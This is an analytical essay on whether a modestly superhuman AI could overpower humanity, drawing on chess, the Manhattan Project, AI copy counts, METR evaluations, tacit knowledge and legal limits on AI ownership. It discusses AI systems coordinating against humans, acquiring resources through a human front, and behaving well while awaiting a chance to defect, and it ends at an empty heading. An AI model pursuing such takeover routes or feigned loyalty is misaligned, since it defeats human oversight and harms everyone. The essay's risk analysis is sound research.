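Chollet used the most intelligent people as evidence about AI. In an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2018), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, he wrote that someone with an IQ of 170 is no more likely to have a great impact in a field than someone with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had 124. Chollet asked how many of the roughly 50,000 people alive with an IQ of 170 or more would solve a problem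 even a tenth as significant as Watson's.

Chollet's examples are weak evidence because people with an IQ of 170 are so rare. About 170 million people have an IQ of 130 or more, over 3,000 times the 50,000 he counts at 170. Even if a person at 170 were a hundred times as likely as others in this larger group to make a great discovery, people at 170 would make only about 3 percent of the group's great discoveries. A list of famous scientists with lower scores therefore cannot show that a higher score makes no difference.

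Chollet also argued that if the brain were the decisive factor in solving problems, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and would take over the world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein, in a response Yudkowsky quotes in his MIRI essay. All three are good answers to the first part of Chollet's claim, since they solved problems that had defeated others. They don't answer the part about taking over the world, since Newton ran the Royal Mint but none of the three came close to ruling a country.

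Yudkowsky's own answer was that no human mind differs enough from other human minds to test the claim. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky argued that Einstein also could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack. If an ability needs ten genetic parts and half the population has each one, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to favour the separate parts strongly, so complex machinery has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. He compared people to cars of the same model with the same engine, in slightly different sizes.

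The genetic argument seems sound, but it rules out only the possibility that some people have mental machinery that others lack. People with the same machinery could still differ greatly in how well it works, because many small genetic differences can add up. The argument also doesn't establish how much more a person can do when that machinery works slightly better.

Yudkowsky then imagined a mind with a brain a hundred times the size of von Neumann's that thought a million times faster and had every human talent to the full. He asked how anyone could conclude from von Neumann's life that such a mind would achieve little, and noted that a Go program had already surpassed human players after teaching itself for three days. He is right that the limits of human ability do not set limits for all minds. Chollet had to assume that they do, because he was arguing that intelligence beyond the human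 level would bring no exceptional power.

But Yudkowsky imagined a mind far beyond a modestly superhuman AI. The human range is useful evidence about an AI that is only somewhat better than the best humans, because such an AI would lie just past the end of that range. If going from average intelligence to von Neumann's brings a person fame and a good income but little control over others, going slightly further should not suddenly bring control. It might if there were a threshold just above the best humans, like the one in Henrich's model at which a group begins to accumulate skills. Nobody has shown whether such a threshold exists.

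An AI might also combine abilities that no person combines. Von Neumann was exceptional at mathematics, and an AI that was equally exceptional at mathematics, persuasion, law, biology and programming would be outside the human range even if it were no better than the best human at any of them. We can't learn much from observing specialists about what one mind could do with all their skills.

### The evidence from chess

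Grace and Vinding both use chess to dispute the claim that humans are nearly alike in ability. Elo ratings predict the results of games, and each 400-point difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by about ten. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points. Guesses on a question-and-answer site for chess players put the gap between an amateur and somebody who moves at random at between 400 and 2,800 points. If those guesses are about right, the gap between a poor player and the champion is large compared with the gap between a poor player and someone with no skill.

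The history of chess computers also suggests that human ability varies widely. Vinding notes that computers could beat a novice in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, after their computing power had grown about a millionfold. If all human players fell within a tiny part of the range of possible skill, computers should have passed the novice and the champion at almost the same time.

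This answers Yudkowsky only in part, because his claim was about brains and a chess rating measures skill. Most of the difference between a beginner and an expert comes from years of practice and from books that record what earlier players learned. A person can gain more than a thousand rating points without any change in the basic design of their brain. People could therefore have nearly identical brains even if their chess skill varies widely, and the wide range of ratings would then be further evidence of how much people gain from accumulated knowledge. Vinding also grants that chess does not reflect all the abilities that matter.

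The wide range of skill still matters to the argument about AI, whatever causes it, because it shows that some people can be far better than others at something that requires thought. The modest power of clever people is therefore not simply due to everyone being equally clever. The better player wins nearly every game of chess, but in society the cleverer person often loses to someone with more money or allies.

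The rules of chess explain much of this contrast. Both players start with the same pieces, and neither may ask for advice. A champion who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player. In business or politics, the less clever side often starts with far more resources and can hire highly intelligent people to make its decisions. A modestly superhuman AI with few resources would face opponents like this, who could also buy advice from other AI systems. It would be in a much stronger position if it could obtain similar resources.

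## What one slightly superhuman mind could do against the work of many people

Premise 2 holds that a mind modestly above one human cannot reproduce humanity's stock of capital, institutions and knowledge alone. That depends on how much human effort the mind would have to match, because "superhuman" can mean better than the best individual, the best organization, or civilization as a whole. A program that writes better code than any programmer is superhuman in the first sense. To surpass the best organization, it would have to do everything that an aircraft manufacturer does with tens of thousands of employees. To surpass civilization, it would have to outdo all such companies and the mines, farms and universities that supply them.

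In some fields, a machine that surpasses the best person also surpasses humanity as a whole. Grace concedes, for example, that a machine only slightly better than the best mathematician is ahead of all humanity if it solves a problem that has defeated everyone. But where people can divide the work, an organization can be thousands of times more capable than any of its members.

### The Manhattan Project

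Grace's main example of work divided among many people is the American project to build the atomic bomb. By her count it took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them. She thinks it plausible that a few individuals halved the labour needed, though she suspects they were mostly the people running the project. A somewhat superhuman mind might likewise greatly reduce the labour that one research project needs. But she thinks that expecting it to produce better weapons than such a project, all by itself, confuses a person with a society and is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

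If the project lasted three years, it took 300,000 person-years of work. A mind that did as much as a hundred people would need 3,000 years to do the same.

That sum overstates how much thinking the project took. Most of the hundred thousand built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and far fewer people worked out how to make a bomb. To match the project's brainwork, an AI would have to replace only the second group, which might be a few thousand people. It would still need the plants, which intelligence alone can't build.

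### Games that one mind can win

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, gives two counterexamples to the idea that one mind cannot match the work of many. The first is the board game Go. People built up knowledge of the game over centuries, and players still learn from teachers and records of old games. The program AlphaGo also started from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed human players after three days of playing only against itself. Yudkowsky argues that not even von Neumann could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the champions. Humanity also developed its methods of reasoning and research without an outside teacher, so he sees no strong reason why a more general system could not overtake them in the same way.

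Yudkowsky's other example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine very inefficiently, presumably because speech carries so little information between them.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky at MIRI, made a similar point in a short reply to Grace. She had argued that the usual case for AI risk proves too much, because it applies equally well to corporations, which pursue goals and can do far more than any individual but haven't destroyed the world. Soares answered that humans can't be combined into a superintelligent corporation. He added that if they could, people should try to give it the right values.

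The Go example refutes premise 2 as a universal claim, since a single program rebuilt and surpassed a body of cumulative knowledge. Its wider importance depends on how many other bodies of knowledge are like Go. A computer can hold the complete rules of Go, play a game very quickly and know for certain who won. Some valuable work is similar, such as making a program run faster or finding a proof that software can check, but most is not. For example, researchers testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks have to wait to see how many patients have them.

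The length of each trial greatly affects how fast a learner can progress. A learner whose trials take one second each can run about 260,000 of them in three days, one after another. If each trial took a month, the same number would take more than 21,000 years. An AI could run many slow trials at once, but it would need laboratories to do so. It could also learn more from each trial than a person would, but only up to a limit. A simulation can sometimes replace the trials if somebody has already measured the world well enough to write it.

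Yudkowsky allows for delays of this kind. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times faster, which is still a huge increase. The gain would presumably be much smaller in medicine or construction, where fewer experiments can be done on a computer.

Chess is also close to the worst case for a crowd, because the players have to agree on one move at a time and can't divide the game into parts to work on separately. Soares seems right that ten thousand average physicists don't add up to an Einstein. But ten thousand average engineers can design and build an airliner, which Einstein could not have done alone, so in much of what gives humans power, groups can do far more than any one of their members.

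### From one mind to many copies

Grace's factor of a hundred thousand protects people only from an AI that runs as a single copy. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* why a developer would be unlikely to run just one. He supposed that AI can do roughly what a human working remotely can do, without being vastly more intelligent than people, and asked how many such workers there would be.

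Karnofsky's answer relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He uses figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for an AI that arrives around 2036. Training it takes about 10^30 operations (individual calculations), and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computers that trained it could therefore run copies for a total of 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year. Karnofsky compares this with a world working-age population of about five billion and an American armed forces less than a hundredth the size of the AI workforce. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the ones they had.

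The number of copies is proportional to the number of operations used in training. Developers have probably used no more than 10^27 operations to train any model so far, a thousandth of 10^30. With 10^27, the same calculation gives about 300,000 copies running for a year, which is three times the workforce of the Manhattan Project but too few to rival humanity.

Copies are more useful than their number suggests when a computer can check the answers. If one copy has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem and the attempts are independent, 300 copies have a 95 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). Making a single copy slightly smarter would not achieve that. Copies of one model also start with the same knowledge and can send each other whole documents in moments, so they may lose less than people do when they divide up a job. But they also have the same blind spots. If the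 model cannot solve a problem at all, all 300 attempts will fail. And if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, a correct answer among 300 is hard to use.

Karnofsky's argument also assumes that the copies work together against humans. Grace points out that it matters how much of the new thinking serves the AI systems' own aims, which she treats as an open question. In one of her scenarios, AI does only a tiny fraction of the world's thinking at first, and most of that goes to tasks people set.

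### How many copies could run in 2026

A similar estimate for today starts from the computers that exist rather than from the cost of training:

equivalent workers = (C ÷ c) × s

C is the available computing power, c is the computing power that one copy needs, and s is how fast a copy works compared with a person. All three are uncertain, and C has to be an assumed round number because companies do not publish full counts of their chips. Ten million leading AI chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would give a C of 10^22. The true figure for 2026 could easily be several times higher.

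For c, Karnofsky's 10^14 may be too low for today's AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a code editor). *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how its own staff use AI, says the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. According to a Russian news report on the same figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. If both numbers describe similar researchers, an hour of an agent's work costs about $53. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, that would pay for about 20 chips, or 2 × 10^16 operations per second. List prices also include profit and other costs, so an agent probably needs less computing power than this.

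The table shows the number of equivalent workers if the world used all of this computing power to run copies.

| Operations per second for one copy | Copies work at human speed | Copies work ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 100 million | 1 billion |
| 10^15 | 10 million | 100 million |
| 10^16 | 1 million | 10 million |

The table leaves out that a copy running nonstop works about four times as many hours as a person with a forty-hour week. But no single developer has all the chips, and one with a tenth of them could run a tenth as many copies. The estimate's range is too wide to show whether AI workers could soon rival humanity in number. Still, even the lowest figure is ten times Grace's count for the Manhattan Project. At OpenAI's prices, a hundred thousand agents running day and night would cost about $46 billion a year, which a large company or a government could afford.

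So premise 2 may be true of one mind and still give little protection, because the first developer of a modestly superhuman AI could probably run enough copies to pass the organizational yardstick. The copies would face the separate problems of what they could own or seize and who would keep their computers running. The estimate also counts every copy as a competent worker, which today's agents are not yet.

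### Where current systems stand

The best AI systems already outperform nearly all individuals in parts of mathematics and programming, where developers can train models by trial and error because software can check the answers. How well they do on longer work is harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made the best-known attempt. It estimates how long human experts take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to show how an AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later estimates for recent models put the doubling time at about four months.

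A model with a horizon of 16 hours fails half the tasks of that length, and a real employee's work is rarely so well specified, so the figure doesn't show that the model could replace an employee for two days. The measurement is also uncertain. By August 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the chart, carried a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent.

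Tenfold increases in the length of tasks an AI can complete do not all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as difficult for an AI as tasks that take half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

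In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

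Records of real work show lower success rates than benchmarks do. From March to October, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. He makes a good case that the chart overstates AI's abilities. Whether the gap is growing is less clear, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate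 the progress.

Whole research projects are harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one to each agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers correctly identified many of the faults, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. The human authors rejected both agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

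Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, a different model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. A thousand more copies might not have helped much, because each would probably have given up on the good ideas too early.

There is also some evidence about AI's effect on an entire organization. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent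 of the speed-up to the use of AI. Readers can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence and noted that speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, so a human organization with better tools achieved the doubling. No developer has publicly shown AI systems doing the work of such an organization by themselves.

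## Which human knowledge an AI already has and which it would have to learn by doing

According to premise 3, a new AI has little of the stock in its own right. The premise is weakest for knowledge. Unlike a factory, a chemistry textbook can be copied at almost no cost, and its owner keeps the original. Current AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a new model starts out knowing more chemistry, law and medicine than one person could read in a lifetime.

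Grace points out that, besides reading what earlier generations wrote, people copy habits, learn directly from one another and inherit objects that contain other people's thinking. A factory's owner benefits from its designers' work, even if nobody wrote down the reasons for the design. She thinks AI systems could probably learn from these sources too, if they had the same opportunities as people.

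Writing captures at least four kinds of knowledge poorly. A welder has skills she can't put into words. She knows that one machine in her workshop jams in damp weather, which interests no one elsewhere. Her employer keeps the recipe for its best alloy secret. Nobody knows how a new alloy will behave until someone makes and tests it.

### What weapons designers could not write down

The best-known study of unwritten skill in an advanced technology is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995). It argued that if nuclear weapons designers retired without training successors, later designers would partly have to reinvent the bomb. It defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

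*Knowing Machines* describes interviews with designers at the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the designers had programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions, but they considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the actual result. The programs left out some of the physics, so designers had to judge which results to trust. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and couldn't. A newcomer trained in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and the country had only about fifty good designers.

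MacKenzie notes that some of these designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests. The laboratories said they needed the tests to keep their skills. The designers also worked on very compact weapons, in which small errors matter more than in a crude bomb.

Countries that tried to copy the first atomic bombs provide better evidence. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bombs, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, at first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He said his team had to repeat all the American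 calculations and experiments.

But the Soviets also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by the war, and nobody knows how much of the four years that took. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and brought their experience home, yet by MacKenzie's dates the British program took five years, from 1947 to 1952. Britain gave the work less priority than Stalin did, but if a lack of tacit knowledge had been the main obstacle, the British should still have had an easier time. MacKenzie also concedes that every country that followed the United States apparently succeeded in its first test, which counts against the strongest version of his argument.

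So the plans did not save the Soviets much work, but able people with no experienced teacher recovered the missing skills within a few years. An AI would have a further advantage, because its developer can copy everything it has learned, including skills that nobody could put into words. If one AI can be trained and then copied, a need for ten years of training is a much smaller obstacle than it is for human designers, who each have to go through it.

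### Beginners in a biology laboratory

If laboratory skill is hard to learn from text, an AI trained on all the text should be of limited help to a beginner. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of the time. The only instruction they received was safety training and a short course on using AI.

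The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

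The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

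Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because practical skill is hard to put into words and a video can show how somebody holds a dish or what healthy cells look like. But 55 percent of the people who had only the internet managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be especially difficult without a mentor. At least some tacit skills seem to take weeks of practice rather than years of apprenticeship.

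AI helps beginners far more when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as beginners with only the internet, and that the models often did better still without a human. Models also do well on questions about what went wrong in an experiment, which scientists supposedly learn to answer by working in a lab. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 percent on a virology test of such questions, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent on their own. So written sources seem to contain a good deal of the know-how that people call tacit.

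Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, show that people's lack of manual skill explains only part of the difference between results on screen and in the laboratory. They read the notebooks and AI conversations of participants in Hong's trial. In the DNA task, 56 people with AI had apparently requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21 percent) made the right product. But many of the 56 had requested extra pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and the success rate among those 29 was 41 percent.

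Many of the others therefore failed at a step that takes no manual skill and that a good enough program could have done for them. The advice they got from the models was often bad, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41 percent may be too high an estimate for everyone, since the people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful with their hands. Still, the trial is weaker evidence that unwritten skill is a barrier than it first appeared. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

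### What firms and states keep secret

Some knowledge is written down but kept secret. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested how much protection secrecy provided. It recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them for a credible design, giving them only unclassified material. They succeeded in producing a credible design (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*).

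Secrecy about the much more complicated hydrogen bomb did not last either. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the bomb's design. The attempt ultimately failed, and MacKenzie writes that it mainly drew attention to the article and confirmed parts of it. By the late 1980s people could read about the design in an illustrated coffee-table book. But plutonium and enriched uranium are much harder to get than the design, so in this case physical capital was a better barrier than secret knowledge.

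Most commercial secrets are mundane. BioSpace's *Cell and gene therapy sector must break the mold to thrive* (2026) reports that makers of cell and gene therapies still keep many production records on paper and are reluctant to share data. An AI that has read all the published biology would not know why a particular company's batches failed.

A competitor's AI would have to repeat a company's failures to learn what the company learned from them. The company's own AI could learn it in an afternoon if somebody scanned the records, and the company has a good reason to scan them, because an AI that can't see them is of little help in preventing the next failure. Secrecy therefore protects this knowledge from outsiders, but not for long from an AI that helps run the business.

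### What nobody knows until someone tries

An AI cannot learn from reading what nobody has discovered. Physicists at Los Alamos planned to set off a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another. They had studied tiny samples made in laboratory machines. When larger amounts began to arrive from reactors in 1944, they found that this plutonium gave off far more stray neutrons than the samples had. The neutrons would have made the bomb fizzle, so the physicists had to abandon the design.

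Some of the best physicists in the world underestimated how much they would have to find out at Los Alamos. According to MacKenzie, a plan from the autumn of 1942 called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but most came from practical problems that had looked simple on paper, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles. A modestly superhuman AI might make better guesses, but it would still have to test them.

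AI systems have begun to run their own experiments. *OpenAI’s GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks to look for cheaper mixtures of chemicals for making a standard test protein. The model designed a batch of experiments, the robots carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six months the protein cost $422 a gram, compared with a previous best of $698.

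The model tested 36,000 mixtures but had only six rounds, about one a month, in which to learn from the results. A larger laboratory could have tested more mixtures in each round, but would not necessarily have finished the rounds sooner. People chose the problem, prepared the chemicals and loaded the plates. Buntz (2026) explains in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the biggest improvement came in the third round. The model had just gained access to the internet, analysis tools and the previous record-holders' paper, but the human team had also improved two of the ingredients, so nobody can say how much of the gain was due to the model.

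AI models are also not yet very good at deciding what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time and asked for the next step. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, but the best of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41 percent of the criteria for the next experiment. The criteria come from what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally good idea. Adding a one-sentence hint showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge but had not seen that it applied.

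This weakness may come partly from what scientists publish. OpenAI writes in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, whereas many tests of AI use pictures that scientists selected for their papers. The papers that models learn from must have the same bias, but a student who joins a laboratory sees the failures every day.

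For now, few companies find AI useful in the laboratory. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54 percent saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1 percent saw it delivering value in the laboratory.

### If every chip worker vanished

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy relies on concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper, for example, knows which boat will leave half empty this week. Hayek used this to argue against central planning, because no planning office could collect millions of such facts before they went out of date. An AI trained on text has the same difficulty, because people rarely write these facts down and they keep changing.

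In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee apply this problem to computer chips, which AI depends on. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. He says thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings a certain machine needs to avoid a certain problem.

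Suppose that making a chip takes a thousand steps and that any failed step ruins it. If each step works 99.9 percent of the time, 37 percent of the chips are good. If each works 99 percent of the time, only about one chip in 23,000 is good. A new crew that was slightly worse at running every machine would therefore produce almost no working chips.

Moving chip-making to another country is a milder version of Lee's thought experiment. In 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, postponed production at its first factory in Arizona, saying it could not find enough people with the skills to install the equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. The factory was making advanced chips by early 2025, less than five years after TSMC announced it. So this know-how can move between countries in a few years if the people who have it help,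 but the Arizona case does not show how long a restart would take without them.

Cotra has two replies to Lee. The first is that AI systems will already have learned the work, because companies will have trained them to do what the Taiwanese engineers do. She expects demand for AI chips to exceed what TSMC can produce, which would make it very profitable to automate the work and build more factories. The second is that AI may become so good at learning in general that it can acquire whatever knowledge it lacks. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

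Lee agrees that building more factories would be profitable but doubts that automating the workers would make it happen. He suspects that chip-makers have already automated most of the routine tasks and keep people on to fix the machines. Cotra's first reply therefore depends on AI systems getting to do the repairs, or at least learning from detailed records of how people do them. The interviewer, Clara Collier, added that chip factories rely on mines and on suppliers of many obscure parts, each of which would be less profitable to automate. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would take over such jobs together.

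The second reply depends on how many attempts it takes to recover a lost setting and how long each attempt takes. Suppose a restarted factory needs 40 rounds of adjustment. If engineers can check an adjustment only on a finished chip, and a chip takes three months to make, the restart takes ten years. If instruments show the fault within a day, it takes less than six weeks. Real factories inspect chips at many points but discover some faults only at the end, so the restart time is probably somewhere between the two. A cleverer engineer needs fewer rounds but can't get chips through the factory much faster.

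The Soviet bomb is the closest precedent, and it suggests years rather than decades. The Soviets had a diagram but no experienced colleagues, much like Lee's survivors with their textbooks. But the chip industry depends on far more specialized machines than the bomb did, and its suppliers are spread over several countries. We can't infer the time needed from the decades people spent developing chips either, because much of that time went into discovering what the manuals now explain.

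An experiment could provide better evidence than either precedent. Researchers could give an AI agent control of an unfamiliar production machine, along with its manual, and count how many attempts it makes and how much material it wastes before the product is good. An experienced engineer from another factory could do the same for comparison. If the agent needed about as many attempts as the engineer, Cotra's second reply would look strong even for work that nobody had trained the agent on. If it needed a hundred times as many, its best chance of learning such work would be from the engineers while they were still there.

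## What an AI lacks without property, rights and trust

An AI that learned everything chip engineers know would still not own a chip factory. Premise 3, that a new AI holds little of the stock in its own right, looks much stronger for institutions than for knowledge, since an AI can copy knowledge, but copying a property deed doesn't make it the owner.

Law gives people power over things and over one another. Ownership lets a woman keep strangers out of a building even when she is far away. Contracts let her rely on what other people will do next year, because a court will make them pay if they don't do it. As an employer, she can tell her staff how to spend the working day. If she holds an office, such as judge or company director, her decisions bind people she has never met. All of this depends on enforcement. If a tenant ignores a judge's order to leave her building, police officers remove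 him, so she doesn't need the strength to do it herself.

### Buying a factory

Suppose an AI agent with no person or company behind it tries to buy a small factory that makes electric motors. It first needs money. Banks open accounts for people and organizations with legal standing, and they have to check who their customers are, so the AI can't open one. It could hold cryptocurrency, which anyone with the secret key can spend, but if a thief copied the key, the AI could not sue him.

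The AI then has to agree on a price and sign a contract. Software already does this routinely. Rules such as America's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act make these contracts valid without recognizing the software as a person, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026), a study of whether the law should treat AI as a person. The law treats the program as an extension of whoever uses it, so if nobody is using it, there is no other party to the seller's contract.

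Next, the seller has to transfer the land and buildings. Land records name a person or an organization as the owner, and an AI is neither. The factory needs permits, insurance and a tax number, and somebody has to answer for mistakes in each application. The AI can't employ the factory's forty workers, because they need an employer they can sue for unpaid wages. A company could own the factory, but if it were registered in Delaware, as many large American firms are, the AI could not sit on its board, because directors there must be human. And if a customer refused to pay for 10,000 motors, the AI could not sue.

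One willing person can remove all these obstacles. A man who sets up a company can open its bank account, sign the contract, register the land, hire the workers and sue the customers, while the AI tells him what to do. The AI would still have no protection against him. He could sell the factory, keep the money and switch the AI off, and the AI could not take him to court.

In ancient Rome, a slave could own nothing, but his master could let him run a business with a fund called a *peculium*. Chesterman notes that some legal scholars have compared AI systems to these slaves, though he thinks slavery is a poor guide to what the law should be. The Roman case suggests that someone without rights can manage a lot of property, but only as long as the owner allows it.

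### Permission, pay and distrust

Grace makes the same point about power in general. Two people may have the same information and technology, but what they can do with it depends on whether others employ them, listen to them, pay them or elect them president. If an AI's power comes mostly from dealing with society, people can limit that power by refusing to give the AI such positions.

People can refuse to pay an AI for its work. Grace expects AI systems to sell their thinking instead of building up a private stock of knowledge, just as households sell their labour instead of founding their own civilizations. A human worker can save her wages and eventually start a business. But an AI presumably doesn't need wages to do the work its developer trained it for, so if it does $200,000 worth of consulting in a year, the money all goes to its owner. Grace allows for a small exception. An AI that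 writes advertisements might word them to help its own aims as well as the client's, which would bring it some influence but no income.

Grace also considers distrust a handicap in itself. People can't yet verify what an AI wants, so even an AI with good intentions is a risky employee. Suppose a firm pays its bookkeeper $60,000 a year and could replace her with an AI for $5,000. If a dishonest bookkeeper could cost the firm $5 million, the $55,000 saving is worthwhile only if the AI raises the yearly risk of that loss by less than 1.1 percentage points. A slight doubt could therefore keep AI out of jobs where one betrayal would be very expensive, but plenty of less sensitive work would remain.

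Distrust protects people only if they act on it, and competition discourages them from doing so. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that let AI decide. People will also trust AI more after years of good service, but an AI waiting for a better opportunity would serve them just as well in those years as an honest one.

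### The legal position in late 2026

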